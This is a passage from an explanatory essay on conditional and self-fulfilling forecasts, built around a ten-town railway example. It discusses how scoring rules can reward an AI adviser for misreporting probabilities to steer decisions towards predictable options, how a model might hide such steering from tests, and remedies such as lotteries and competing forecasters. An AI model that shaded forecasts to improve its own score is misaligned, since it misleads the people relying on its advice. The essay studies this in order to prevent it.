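| 90% | 90% | Its money makes no difference |
| 5% | 5% | The line is hopeless either way |
| 5% | 90% | Its money would ruin the line's chances |

The last pair makes no sense as a description of railways, but it would come true, because the other towns would stay away if town 4 committed and join if it held back.

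The condition has to cover everyone whose reaction to the forecast affects the outcome. If the council asks what happens when at least six towns commit and what happens when fewer do, the answers are 90% and 5% whatever the adviser publishes, because the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing how many towns commit.

These figures hold only if nobody else reacts to the forecast in a way that affects the outcome. For example, if a bank reads it before deciding what interest to charge the railway company, the condition should also mention the loan. But each addition makes the condition more complicated and further from anything the council controls, since no single council can decide that six towns will commit.

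### A pledge that binds only if five others sign

The towns can close this gap with conditional pledges. Each council signs a pledge to pay its share only if at least five other towns sign by a set date, which makes the condition in the forecast a term of the agreement. If too few towns sign, the council owes nothing and can spend the money on something else.

Suppose a council would otherwise build bus lanes, which have an expected value of 40, and can't afford both projects. If we ignore any benefit from a line that other towns pay for, the council's choices have the following expected values.

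| Other towns that join | Bus lanes | Unconditional commitment | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Five or more | 40 | 90 | 90 |

An unconditional commitment is a gamble on what the neighbours will do. If *q* is the probability that at least five of them join, it is better than bus lanes only if

90q + 5(1 − q) > 40

So *q* must be above about 41%. A council that has read a 5% forecast, and expects its neighbours to have read it too, won't be that confident. But a council can pledge without any confidence in its neighbours, because the pledge does as well as bus lanes if they stay out and much better if they join. The pledge also binds only when the line has a 90% chance, so that is the figure that matters to each town, and at 90% the first nine towns in the example are all willing to pay.

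Pledges can still fail. If a council could use the line without paying, it might hope six others will sign so that it can have both the railway and the bus lanes. Requiring all ten signatures would remove that temptation but let any one town block the project. A deadline that gives ten councils enough time to meet also delays the bus lanes if the pledges fall short. The towns need to know that the 90% describes the effect of their commitments.

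### Learning that something happened and making it happen

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example of a conditional forecast that would badly mislead a decision-maker. Its author imagined being a senior policymaker deciding whether to support a legislated pause on training the most advanced AI models, and asked the model Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. The forecast was 62% if the United States passed a pause before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't.

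The model put the chance of a disaster almost eight times as high with a pause because, in its written reasoning, it treated a pause as a sign that some shock had occurred. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, since the president and Congress opposed such measures. If they passed one within weeks anyway, a shock had probably forced them to act, and such a shock would probably come with heavy damage. Most people would instead take the forecast to mean that the pause itself makes a disaster more likely. FutureSearch considers the model's answer well reasoned but thinks it addresses the wrong question.

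Some invented numbers show how a pause with no effect at all could produce exactly these forecasts. Suppose there is a 65% chance of a disaster if a shock occurs and a 5% chance if none does. A shock has occurred in 95% of the cases in which the pause passes and in 5% of the cases in which it doesn't. Then

P(disaster | pause passes) = 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.62
P(disaster | no pause) = 0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.08

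These figures answer the question "How likely is a disaster, given that we learn a pause has passed?" An insurer reading the news would want to know that. A policymaker needs to know what would happen if the government imposed a pause regardless of whether a shock had occurred. Researchers who study causes write this as do(pause). With a 1.5% chance that the pause passes, the overall chance of a shock is 6.35%, so

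P(disaster | do(pause)) = 0.0635 × 0.65 + 0.9365 × 0.05 ≈ 0.088

The chance without a pause is also 8.8%, since the pause makes no difference. Now suppose a pause would halve the risk, with or without a shock. Imposing one would then cut the chance of disaster from 8.8% to 4.4%. But the forecast given that a pause passes would be 31%, so the pause would still look almost four times as dangerous as doing nothing.

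The adviser could make the same mistake about the rail line. Suppose it gets its 90% from regions where six towns committed and a railway followed. If those towns committed because surveys had found easy ground to build on, the ground explains part of their success. Ten towns in the hills could all sign pledges and still have a much lower chance of getting a railway.

### When a conditional forecast can guide a decision

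FutureSearch sells what it calls decision forecasts, which are meant to estimate the effects of a choice. It acknowledges that it has no general method for separating causes from correlations. Its approach relies on four conditions, which it drew from cases where conditional forecasts had gone wrong.

1. A specific person is deciding. Otherwise the forecaster starts to ask what would lead to the decision.
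2. The decision-maker supplies the background. An outsider may not know enough to add anything useful.
3. The decision is soon. If it is far off, the forecaster also has to predict how the world will change in the meantime.
4. The decision is hard to reverse. If Congress could pass next month what it rejects this month, the two alternatives may lead to much the same future.

Grantmaking suits this kind of forecast. One funder decides, the application supplies the background, the decision comes within the current funding round, and the funder can rarely recover the money. Committees don't meet the first condition, a single decision-maker, because their decisions depend on the members' incentives and how they deal with one another. A forecaster who considers why a divided committee would agree, or why it might delay, soon starts predicting the events behind the decision instead of its effects.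 Town councils are committees too, so a plan that needs six councils depends on six such decisions.

FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* tests the approach on a harder case, a company board's choice between keeping and replacing its chief executive. The case is harder because a board that keeps its chief executive can change its mind at the next meeting, knows things that outsiders don't, and can't make a candidate accept the job. The forecaster predicted earnings per share three years ahead under each choice for eight companies. The median forecast was lower with a replacement at all eight, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

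When FutureSearch repeated the forecasts, seven of the eight differences were within 30 cents of their earlier values. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can repeat the same mistake, and nobody will ever see what each company would have earned under the other choice.

FutureSearch also asked for ordinary forecasts of the same earnings. At five of the eight companies, these fell outside the range between the forecasts for keeping and replacing the chief executive, although they should fall within it because every board will do one or the other. At the software company Intuit, the ordinary forecast was $26.80 a share, compared with $24.83 if the board kept the chief executive and $23.00 if it replaced them. Forecasts from separate requests can therefore differ by more than the effect a user is trying to measure. FutureSearch has the forecaster estimate both alternatives together, and a council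 should do the same.

Small changes in wording also affected the forecasts. FutureSearch had previously asked about appointing a named, willing successor within weeks, and had forecast that a replacement would help several companies. In the new version, the board removed the chief executive before searching for a successor, and the forecast benefit disappeared. "Replace the chief executive" and "build a railway" are therefore too vague to be actions in a conditional forecast. The effect also depended on which outcome was forecast. Replacing Elon Musk made almost no difference to Tesla's forecast earnings but cut its median forecast share price by about a quarter.

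### Predicting both outcomes for each person

Hospitals and welfare offices face the same problem when they forecast what will happen to individuals. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model rated patients with asthma as low risk because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that made their ratings low.

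Their solution is to predict each person's potential outcomes, meaning what would happen with the treatment and what would happen without it. Let Y₁ be the outcome with treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it, and let D be 1 if the patient receives treatment and 0 otherwise. An ordinary forecast predicts

Y = D × Y₁ + (1 − D) × Y₀

An ordinary forecast mixes the effect of a treatment with a guess about who will receive it. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, and doctors have been giving it to 95% of them. The ordinary forecast is a 5.75% risk of death, which is close to the risk with intensive care and doesn't show that the risk without it is 20%.

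The mixture also explains why a single figure is so easy to misread. Applied to the rail line, "a 5% chance" could mean any of three things:

- 5% whatever you do, which is a reason to drop the plan
- 5% unless you act, which may be a reason to act
- 5% if everyone carries on as usual, which tells a gambler how to bet but leaves the council without the comparison it needs

Zezulka and Genin argue that statistical forecasts normally have the last meaning, but that people deciding what to do tend to take them in one of the other senses. An employment office might decide that someone at high risk of long-term unemployment is a hopeless case. In Swiss records, the same researchers had found that high-risk workers were less likely to get into the most effective training programmes, even though they stood to benefit most. Reporting a worker's prospects with and without training would prevent that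 misreading.

Separate predictions also help people who disagree about goals. One official may want to train the workers who would gain the most, while another wants to help those who are worst off. Both can use the same pair of figures. If the adviser just recommends the workers who best serve one official's goal, the other can't tell what would be lost by choosing them.

This proposal works best when many people have received each treatment and the reasons were recorded. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that statistical methods struggle to predict the effects of something nobody has tried, which makes the proposal harder to apply to unprecedented plans. They also assume that publishing the two predictions doesn't change either one. That could fail if doctors heard that a patient would do well in hospital and became careless. The assumption is safer when the people who decide don't also carry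 out the decision. The rail towns would do both, and a 90% forecast might make them less careful about supervising the work.

### When the user may not follow through

Suppose five other towns have signed the pledge, so that this council's signature would bring it into force. The council has a history of stopping payments halfway through a project, and the adviser thinks there is only a 40% chance that it will keep paying this time. If it pays, the line has a 90% chance. If it stops, the chance falls to 5%. Overall, the line's chance after the council signs is

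0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39

That gives rail an expected value of 39, just below the 40 for bus lanes. Should the adviser tell the council that the plan has a 90% chance or a 39% chance?

The philosopher David Estlund's example of a chicken dance, which is easy to do but almost certain not to happen, supports the higher figure. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020) uses it against people who reject a theory of justice because no society will ever live up to it. They assume without proof that a society cannot do what it will not do. Estlund wrote in the earlier *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that when people fail to meet a standard, the fault might lie in their behavior instead of in the standard.

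Estlund adds the case of Messy Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to do otherwise. Bill has no phobia or compulsion and could easily take the rubbish to the kerb, so his selfishness doesn't excuse him. It still wouldn't if everyone else had the same excuse, since each person's case would be as weak as his. By the same reasoning, a council's unwillingness to pay for a plan doesn't make the plan infeasible.

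But Estlund is defending standards of justice and says explicitly that the argument is not a defence of practical proposals. If a society ought to build certain institutions and comply with their rules, but will not comply even if it builds them, Estlund thinks it arguably should not build them. The council might likewise be wrong to sign a pledge it will break, even though it ought to both sign and pay.

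The best-known version of this problem is Professor Procrastinate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job interview. If the professor agrees and does the work, the student will get an excellent job. If the professor declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a less good job. If the professor agrees but does nothing, the student will get no job. The professor could do the work but, after agreeing, would put it off until it was too late.

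Actualists say that the professor should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilists say that the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best available course of action. Both sides can agree on what the professor is able to do and will do. Their dispute is partly about which of the professor's possible actions count as relevant options.

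Each answer has an unwelcome consequence. Actualism seems to let people escape a duty by being the kind of people who won't perform it. Possibilism can require a first step that leads to the worst result. Under possibilism, the professor ought to agree even if the professor's failure to comment would ruin the student. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and do the work, but also a conditional duty to decline if the work will not get done.

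It seems right to advise the professor to decline, which critics take as evidence against possibilism. Some possibilists answer that an adviser also has to do the best thing available, even if that means giving false advice. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what you say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, you shouldn't say "turn right".

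That defence is a poor guide for an AI adviser. It would let the adviser call rail impossible because it expected the council to mismanage the project, and the council would never learn that the main obstacle was the risk of its own payments stopping. The adviser can avoid taking sides by reporting that the line has a 90% chance if the council keeps paying and that the council has a 40% chance of doing so. It can also report that the line's overall chance is 39% if the council signs and nothing else changes. The 39% matters for tonight's vote, and the other two figures show how to improve it. If the council paid its whole share into a protected account before work began, it could no longer stop funding the line halfway, and rail would be worth 90.

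In the 1978 essay that introduced the professor, Smith also counts a future action as within someone's ability only if wanting now to perform it would lead them to do so. A council with a protected account meets this condition, but one that merely hopes its successors will keep paying may not.

When several people have to act, each may have a good excuse for not acting if the others won't. In another of Estlund's examples, a patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. An operation without stitches would make the death agonising. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody will stitch the wound, and Patch has no wound to stitch. Yet something has gone wrong. Estlund concludes that some moral requirements apply to a combination of people's actions without applying to any one person.

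If an adviser told each doctor only what the other was going to do, both predictions would be accurate, but the patient would die. The rail towns are in a similar position when each asks about its own commitment. The adviser should also report what would happen if the parties acted together, and suggest a way to do so, such as the conditional pledge.

### Whether people can predict their own choices

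Some philosophers would object to giving the council a forecast of its own vote. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi argues that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what they will do. If Levi is right, councillors who are still deciding can't use an estimate of how likely they are to choose rail.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, disagrees. Someone choosing a drink with dinner can judge that they are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol. If a university raises its job offer by $10,000, an undecided candidate may reasonably think they are now more likely to accept. Ruling out such judgments would also rule out judgments about other things. Suppose you are deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you choose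 Iraq. You could not then estimate the chance that she will worry, because it equals the chance that you will choose Iraq.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a limited version of Levi's view. They compare a person who is deliberating to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. The old arrival time no longer applies, and the new one has not appeared. Similarly, a detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it is between estimates while thinking over new evidence. Liu and Price accept that the disagreement is partly about what counts as an estimate, since the detective may well remember the 75%.

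Both sides accept that other people can predict your choice while you are making it, and this is the more useful point for an AI adviser. The adviser can therefore forecast the council's vote, and the question is what the councillors should do with the forecast. Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that predicting and deciding answer different questions. Evidence about your habits helps you predict whether you will do something, but you decide whether to do it by weighing its advantages and disadvantages. If a close friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you believe her, you still have to decide whether to adopt. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, you may think that she knows you well.

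Hieronymi also explains that it is reasonable to stop deliberating and plan around an outcome when the outcome doesn't depend on your decision. You can't tell whether it does from the probability alone. If you have a 30% chance of developing an illness and can't change that, you have nothing to decide, even though the outcome is uncertain. But you still have to decide whether to marry your partner even if you are certain that you will, because the wedding depends on your decision. A forecast that the council has a 2% chance of voting for rail therefore gives the council no reason to treat rail as outside its control.

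*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a philosopher who says it is always fallacious to argue that you should do something because you probably will, or that you shouldn't because you probably won't. Under this rule, the council can still consider its record of missed payments, because the payments come after the vote and affect what signing the pledge would achieve. But the adviser's forecast of tonight's vote has no bearing on the merits of voting yes.

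People can also use predictions about their own conduct to avoid responsibility for it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man with a windfall who says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. He agrees that saving it or repairing his house would be better, but insists he is only making a prediction, one that anyone who knows him would confirm. The prediction may be right, but he is treating his own decision as if it were somebody else's. If he gave the money to his sister to look after, he would be using the same prediction responsibly. Likewise, when a council says "we never finish these things," its adviser should tell it what would help it finish this one.

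### Wordings to use

FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, who will decide soon, and to treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical. It also tells the forecaster to account for how other people would realistically respond, since a public grant may attract further donors. The wordings below adapt that approach to the rail line. Users can replace the bracketed words with their own details.

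Instead of "Will the line be built?", a user could ask, "How likely is the railway company to open the line by [date] if at least six of the ten towns commit [amount] each by [date], and how likely is it if fewer do? Give both estimates in the same answer."

To find out whether a forecast could affect its own result, a reader can ask the forecaster, "Who could read this forecast and then affect the result? Would either of your figures change if those people believed it? If so, could you add their behavior to the condition and estimate again?"

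To help separate causes from signs, someone asking for a forecast can add, "Assume that the towns commit because of the pledge described below, not because of news about the line's prospects. Everything that is true today stays true. Tell me about anything that might have caused both the commitments and the success in the past cases you use."

This prompt describes the council's own choice: "Our council votes tonight on whether to sign a pledge that binds us only if at least five other towns sign by [date]. Compare what would happen if we sign with what would happen if we don't. Account for how the other towns might respond to our decision, and state how many you expect to sign in each case. Do not use the chance that we will vote yes as a reason for or against the pledge."

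To deal with follow-through, people can prompt the AI with "Give the probability that the line opens if we make every payment. Separately, give the probability that we will make every payment, and list the steps we could take now to raise it."

To clarify a low figure, a group can ask the AI, "Does this probability hold whatever we do, only if we do nothing, or only if everyone behaves as usual? Name the people whose decisions would raise it most, and keep the plan on the list while we ask them."

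## Rewarding accuracy without steering the choice

Even a carefully worded question can get a misleading answer if the forecaster gains by giving one. Someone who commissions an adviser usually checks its forecasts against what happened, then pays, replaces or retrains it accordingly. Standard ways of grading forecasts give honest forecasts the best expected score when a forecast can't influence events. When it can, the same methods may reward a forecaster for stopping a plan that would have worked.

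### Grading a probability forecast

The most common grade is the Brier score, which G. W. Brier proposed in 1950 in a journal of weather research. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected loss is

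(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if r equals p. The second depends on how unpredictable the event is. No forecast of tomorrow's rain can change the second term, so the forecaster does best by reporting p. A grading method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Another example is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use an equivalent measure to train language models.

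For the rail line, the published forecast changes the second term. If the adviser publishes 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it publishes 90%, the expected loss is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Both forecasts are accurate, but the adviser gets a better score for the one that stops the project.

The adviser scores better when the outcome is predictable, whether it is good or bad. If the towns' commitments made the line 97% likely, the expected loss would be about 0.029, and the adviser would do better by publishing the high figure. But this would be true only if the line's chance were above 95%. Few ambitious plans are that likely to succeed, and a plan is almost certain to fail if nobody supports it.

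### When a false forecast scores best

Small changes to a 5% forecast leave the rail line's chance at 5%, so the adviser gains nothing by shading the figure. People often react more gradually than the ten towns do, and the best-scoring forecast may then be false. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses a case in which the true probability moves part of the way from its original value p towards the published forecast r:

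f(r) = αr + (1 − α)p

Suppose p is 30% and α is 0.2. The only accurate forecast is 30%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.21. A forecast of 23.3% would lower the true probability to 28.7% and reduce the expected loss to about 0.207. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it scores better because the event has become easier to predict. If α is 0.5, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0%, even though the event would then happen 15% of the time.

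Chan proves that every strictly proper scoring rule creates this incentive unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. In the example, an adviser has an incentive to understate chances below 50% and overstate those above it, which would make doubtful plans look even more doubtful. The incentive reverses if people react against confident forecasts, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems certain.

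The problem extends beyond Chan's formula. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if people's reactions vary smoothly and come from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is exactly 0% or 100%. An honest forecast scores best only if changing it slightly would not improve the score by shifting the event's probability, and that would be a coincidence. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The simulations used simple, randomly generated reactions, so they don't show how large the error would be in practice.

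If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts move events, a different scoring rule can keep the error as small as desired. But the stakes must vary enormously. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly near one half. With three outcomes, such as a line that opens on time, opens late or never opens, no scoring rule can remove the error.

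### Talking down a better option

Conditional forecasts allow one accurate answer for each option, but the forecaster can still influence which option people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time. The decision-maker takes whichever action is forecast as more likely to succeed, then scores the forecaster only on the forecast for that action.

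Suppose action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to choose action 1 and has an expected log score of −0.693. A forecaster who claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance leads the decision-maker to choose action 2, which halves the chance of success. This forecaster's expected score is higher, at −0.562, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The forecast for action 2 is accurate, and nobody tests the false forecast for action 1 because that action isn't taken.

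When a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, an honest report about the best action may not earn the forecaster the highest expected score. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can prevent this if it treats all outcomes alike and gives no credit for an outcome being good.

An adviser to the council could do the same. Suppose the towns have agreed on conditional pledges, so the true chances are 90% for rail, 80% for bus lanes and 95% for the wider road. The expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.0475, so the adviser gets its best grade if the council widens the road, and many such decisions would give it an excellent record. It can get this result by reporting 20% for rail, 50% for bus lanes and an honest 95% for the road. The council then values rail at 20, bus lanes at 25 and the road at 28.5, so it chooses the road, which is the worst of the three.

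*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a market with many forecasters can have the same flaw. For example, a company plans to invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market forecasts a two-thirds chance for solar and two fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If the trader reports this, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the trader thinks is the worse investment, and the trader expects to profit from the correction.

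In these examples, the forecast for the chosen option is true. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee this, although a suitable condition ensures that an accurate forecast exists. Suppose a council will choose a long shot only if its forecast chance of success is at least 10%, and will otherwise choose a safer project with a 50% chance. The long shot's true chance is 5%. An honest forecaster gets the safer project chosen and expects a Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 10% for the long shot gets it chosen and expects a loss of only 0.05, even though the forecast for the chosen option is false.

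Some advisers, such as a firm that hopes to design the railway, also benefit from approval itself. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows how a decision-maker could allow for the resulting exaggeration. Suppose the council wants to approve rail only if its chance of success is above 40%, and the firm would accept up to 0.09 of extra expected Brier loss to win approval. Since 0.3² = 0.09, the firm will exaggerate by up to 30 points, so the council can require a forecast of 70%. A firm that believes the chance is 45% will claim 70%, but one that believes it is 35% won't. The council then approves the same plans it would have approved if the firm had reported honestly.

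The council would have to know how much the firm values approval, and could no longer take the reported probabilities at face value. Lovén and Tarkoma's model also penalizes the firm for exaggerating whether or not it wins approval, but in practice a council can't score the forecast for a railway it never built.

### Leaving some of the choice to chance

A forecaster has less reason to lie about an option that the decision-maker might try. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that the decision-maker choose at random, giving every option some chance, and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the option chosen. The council might choose rail with probability 98% and the other two options with probability 1% each. If the lottery selects the road, the adviser's score for the road is multiplied by 100. On average, each option contributes its ordinary score, as if the council had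 tried all three. Understating rail's prospects still makes the council less likely to build it, but no longer improves the adviser's expected score.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless every question has some chance of being picked and the rarely picked ones count for more.

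Every option needs some chance of being chosen if scores are to reward accurate forecasts about all of them. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that will never be tried, any given report would earn both the same expected score, so the score can't reward each for stating their own belief. Chen and colleagues conclude that experts have "no incentive to be accurate on actions that are never tested".

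The lottery lowers the council's expected value only from 90 to 88.9. Following through is harder, because the council would occasionally have to widen the road after learning that this was its worst option. For some decisions, even a small chance of the worst option would be unacceptable. Reducing that chance makes the scores more erratic, since the score for an option with a 0.1% chance must be multiplied by 1,000. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way takes more and more data as the probabilities shrink. Adjusting the scores is essential, because Boeken and colleagues' impossibility result still holds when every option has some chance of being chosen but the scores are left unadjusted.

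### Paying the forecaster by results

The decision-maker can instead give the forecaster a stake in the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to giving an adviser shares in the project. If the adviser earns a dollar for each point of value the council obtains, it expects $90 from recommending rail, $40 from bus lanes and $28.50 from the road, so its interests match the council's.

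Shares can also reveal how good the adviser thinks its recommendation is. The council could sell one share for $1, the next for $2 and so on. Each share would pay a dollar per point of value. An adviser that expects 90 points will buy until the price reaches $90, so the number of shares it buys shows its estimate.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in general, such a scheme can reward honesty about the recommended action's expected value, but not about the probabilities behind it. The council could not tell a 90% chance of 100 points from a guaranteed 90 points. Any reward for accuracy about the other details would again encourage the adviser to recommend options that are easy to predict.

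Boeken and colleagues found a way to avoid this limit when the decision-maker knows roughly how far apart the options are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the council's three options have expected values of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.285, so the smallest difference is 0.115. The council could add an accuracy bonus of at most 0.11, because a bonus that small wouldn't make up for what the adviser would lose by steering the council to a worse option. If two options might be almost equally good, the bonus has to be close to zero.

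Payment by results also requires the council to put a number on what it wants. If it pays the adviser according to ticket sales, the adviser has no reason to consider a family living beside the track. Hudson warns that the method can also fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker values or makes it harder to report the results honestly. If there are several advisers, none should be able to profit when the railway does badly, since an adviser who had bet against it would gain from giving bad advice.

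### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy uses at least two forecasters and pays each one only for beating the others. With two, each receives its own accuracy score minus its rival's:

reward = own score − rival's score

An easier option raises both forecasters' scores equally, so neither gains by steering the decision-maker towards it. The decision-maker chooses the option that looks best when each is judged by its most favorable forecast.

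The proof shows that when a lie would change the decision, a rival can win by reporting the truth. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose both forecasters give action 1 a 20% chance. The decision-maker takes action 2 and both forecasters score zero. If one forecaster switches to the true 50%, the decision-maker takes action 1. The honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one wins by 0.09. If a forecaster instead exaggerates a poor option until it looks best, a rival can win by reporting the truth about that option without changing the choice. In equilibrium, therefore, both forecasters are honest about the best option and the decision-maker takes it. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this.

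Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and the training method deliberately let the forecasting models learn from their effect on the decision-maker's choice. Models trained on accuracy alone steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different forecasts from one model removed steering that the model had already learned, faster than taking away the incentive to steer did.

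The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real advisers may disagree, and an honest optimist can then mislead a decision-maker who trusts the most favorable forecast. The decision-maker can instead average two forecasts, which Hudson proves also works if the forecasters are equally well informed and the decision-maker maximizes expected value. But if both advisers wrongly believe that rail has a 5% chance, neither has any reason to correct the other.

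The options also need enough detail. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A forecaster could still influence what the professor orders, for example by predicting a disappointing meal so that the professor picks something cheap. Long lists are manageable because the forecasters can compare one half of the list with the other and then divide the better half again. A thousand options would need about ten comparisons.

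The table below compares an honest adviser with one that steers the council towards the road by reporting 20% for rail and 50% for bus lanes. Higher rewards are better, so Brier losses appear as negative numbers.

| How the council rewards the adviser | Expected reward for honesty | Expected reward for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the chosen option | −0.09 | −0.0475 |
| Random choice with reweighted scores | −0.30 | −0.88 |
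| One cent per point of value, in dollars | 0.90 | 0.285 |
| Competition with an honest rival | 0 | −0.49 |

Competition between two AI advisers seems the most practical remedy for a council, since a second forecast costs little and the council doesn't have to build projects chosen by lottery. The advisers should come from different developers and research separately.

### Whether a trained AI system would respond

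A human forecaster can think about how to earn a bonus, but an AI system may not pursue its score, depending on how its developer trained it. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish training that rewards a model for changing the outcome from training that treats each outcome as fixed. When a developer trains a model on questions that are already settled, each adjustment moves the forecast closer to what happened, and the model gets no credit for making an event more predictable.

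Under suitable conditions, repeated training of this kind leads to self-consistent forecasts without favoring one over another. The first guess then affects which one the training reaches, as with the newspaper's forecasts of bank runs. A rail adviser that starts at 30% will learn to forecast 5%, and the towns will lose their railway even though the adviser has not acted strategically.

Hudson describes several ways a model could still come to steer. It might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to. It might learn from historical data to aim for accuracy, then pursue that aim where it can affect events. A developer might also use a training method that does not work by small adjustments towards each outcome.

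Selecting among finished models can also favor forecasts that steer the choice, even if no model thinks strategically. If a company tests one version of its adviser that always publishes 5% for rail and another that always publishes 90%, the pessimistic version will probably get the better Brier score, and the company will keep it. A council that hires whichever adviser had the best record last year creates the same selection pressure.

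Buyers can look for steering by asking the same conditional question twice, saying once that the forecast will guide the council's choice and once that it will stay sealed until after the decision. The adviser should give the line the same chance if six towns commit in both versions. A consistent difference over many repetitions would suggest that the adviser is adjusting its figures to influence the reader, although a model that recognised the test might hide this. Buyers should also ask whether the developer chose the model by its record on live, public questions, and whether people could have acted on those forecasts.

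### Forecasts that no outcome can test

Even an adviser that doesn't aim to steer the choice can keep making the same mistake if nobody tries the options it rejects. Suppose it reviews 100 plans for a council, gives 40 of them a 90% chance of success, and calls the other 60 infeasible. The council tries only the 40, and 36 succeed, so the adviser appears perfectly calibrated. Its record would look the same even if 30 of the rejected plans would have worked.

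The adviser is scored only on plans that the council tries, so it can protect its record by advising against every doubtful one. A more useful adviser would also recommend plans that it correctly gives a 50% chance of success. Its expected Brier loss would be 0.25 on each of these, compared with 0.09 on a plan with a 90% chance, so it would look worse if judged only on average accuracy.

A council that publishes an adviser's accuracy should therefore state how many of the adviser's forecasts were tested and what happened to the rest. Forecasts about rejected plans should count as unknown. If the council counts them as correct because the plans never happened, it gives the adviser credit just because the council followed its advice.

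### Trying a few rejected options

The most direct check is to try some of the plans that the adviser rejected. Suppose a foundation's adviser has rejected 200 small projects, giving each a 5% chance of success, and the foundation funds ten of them at random. If three succeed, the best estimate is that about 60 of the 200 would have succeeded, although with only ten trials the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But if each project had a 5% chance, three or more successes would occur only about 1% of the time, so the foundation would have good reason to distrust the adviser's rejections.

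The foundation has to choose the ten projects by lottery. If its staff picked the most promising ones, their success would be weak evidence about the other 190. The adviser also should not know in advance which projects will be tried, just as students should not know which exam question will be marked. If some projects are more likely to be selected than others, the foundation should give less weight to each result from the likelier ones.

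The ten towns can test part of the adviser's forecast without building the railway. If the adviser says that fewer than six towns would ever commit, the towns can circulate the conditional pledge and count the signatures. This takes little effort and could disprove the adviser's main reason for rejecting the plan. It would not test whether the company would build the line once six towns had signed.

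### Comparing places that did try

Evidence about large projects has to come mostly from elsewhere. The council could find regions where at least six towns committed and describe each one to the adviser as it stood before the decision, without revealing what happened next. It could then compare the adviser's forecasts with the results. This check is weaker if the adviser's training data included those results, so recent or obscure cases are best.

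Boeken and colleagues provide a way to grade such forecasts without favoring predictable options. It estimates the squared gap between the forecast and the true frequency, leaving out the part of the Brier loss that comes from unpredictability. For n comparable cases with the same forecast r and an observed success rate s, the estimate is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

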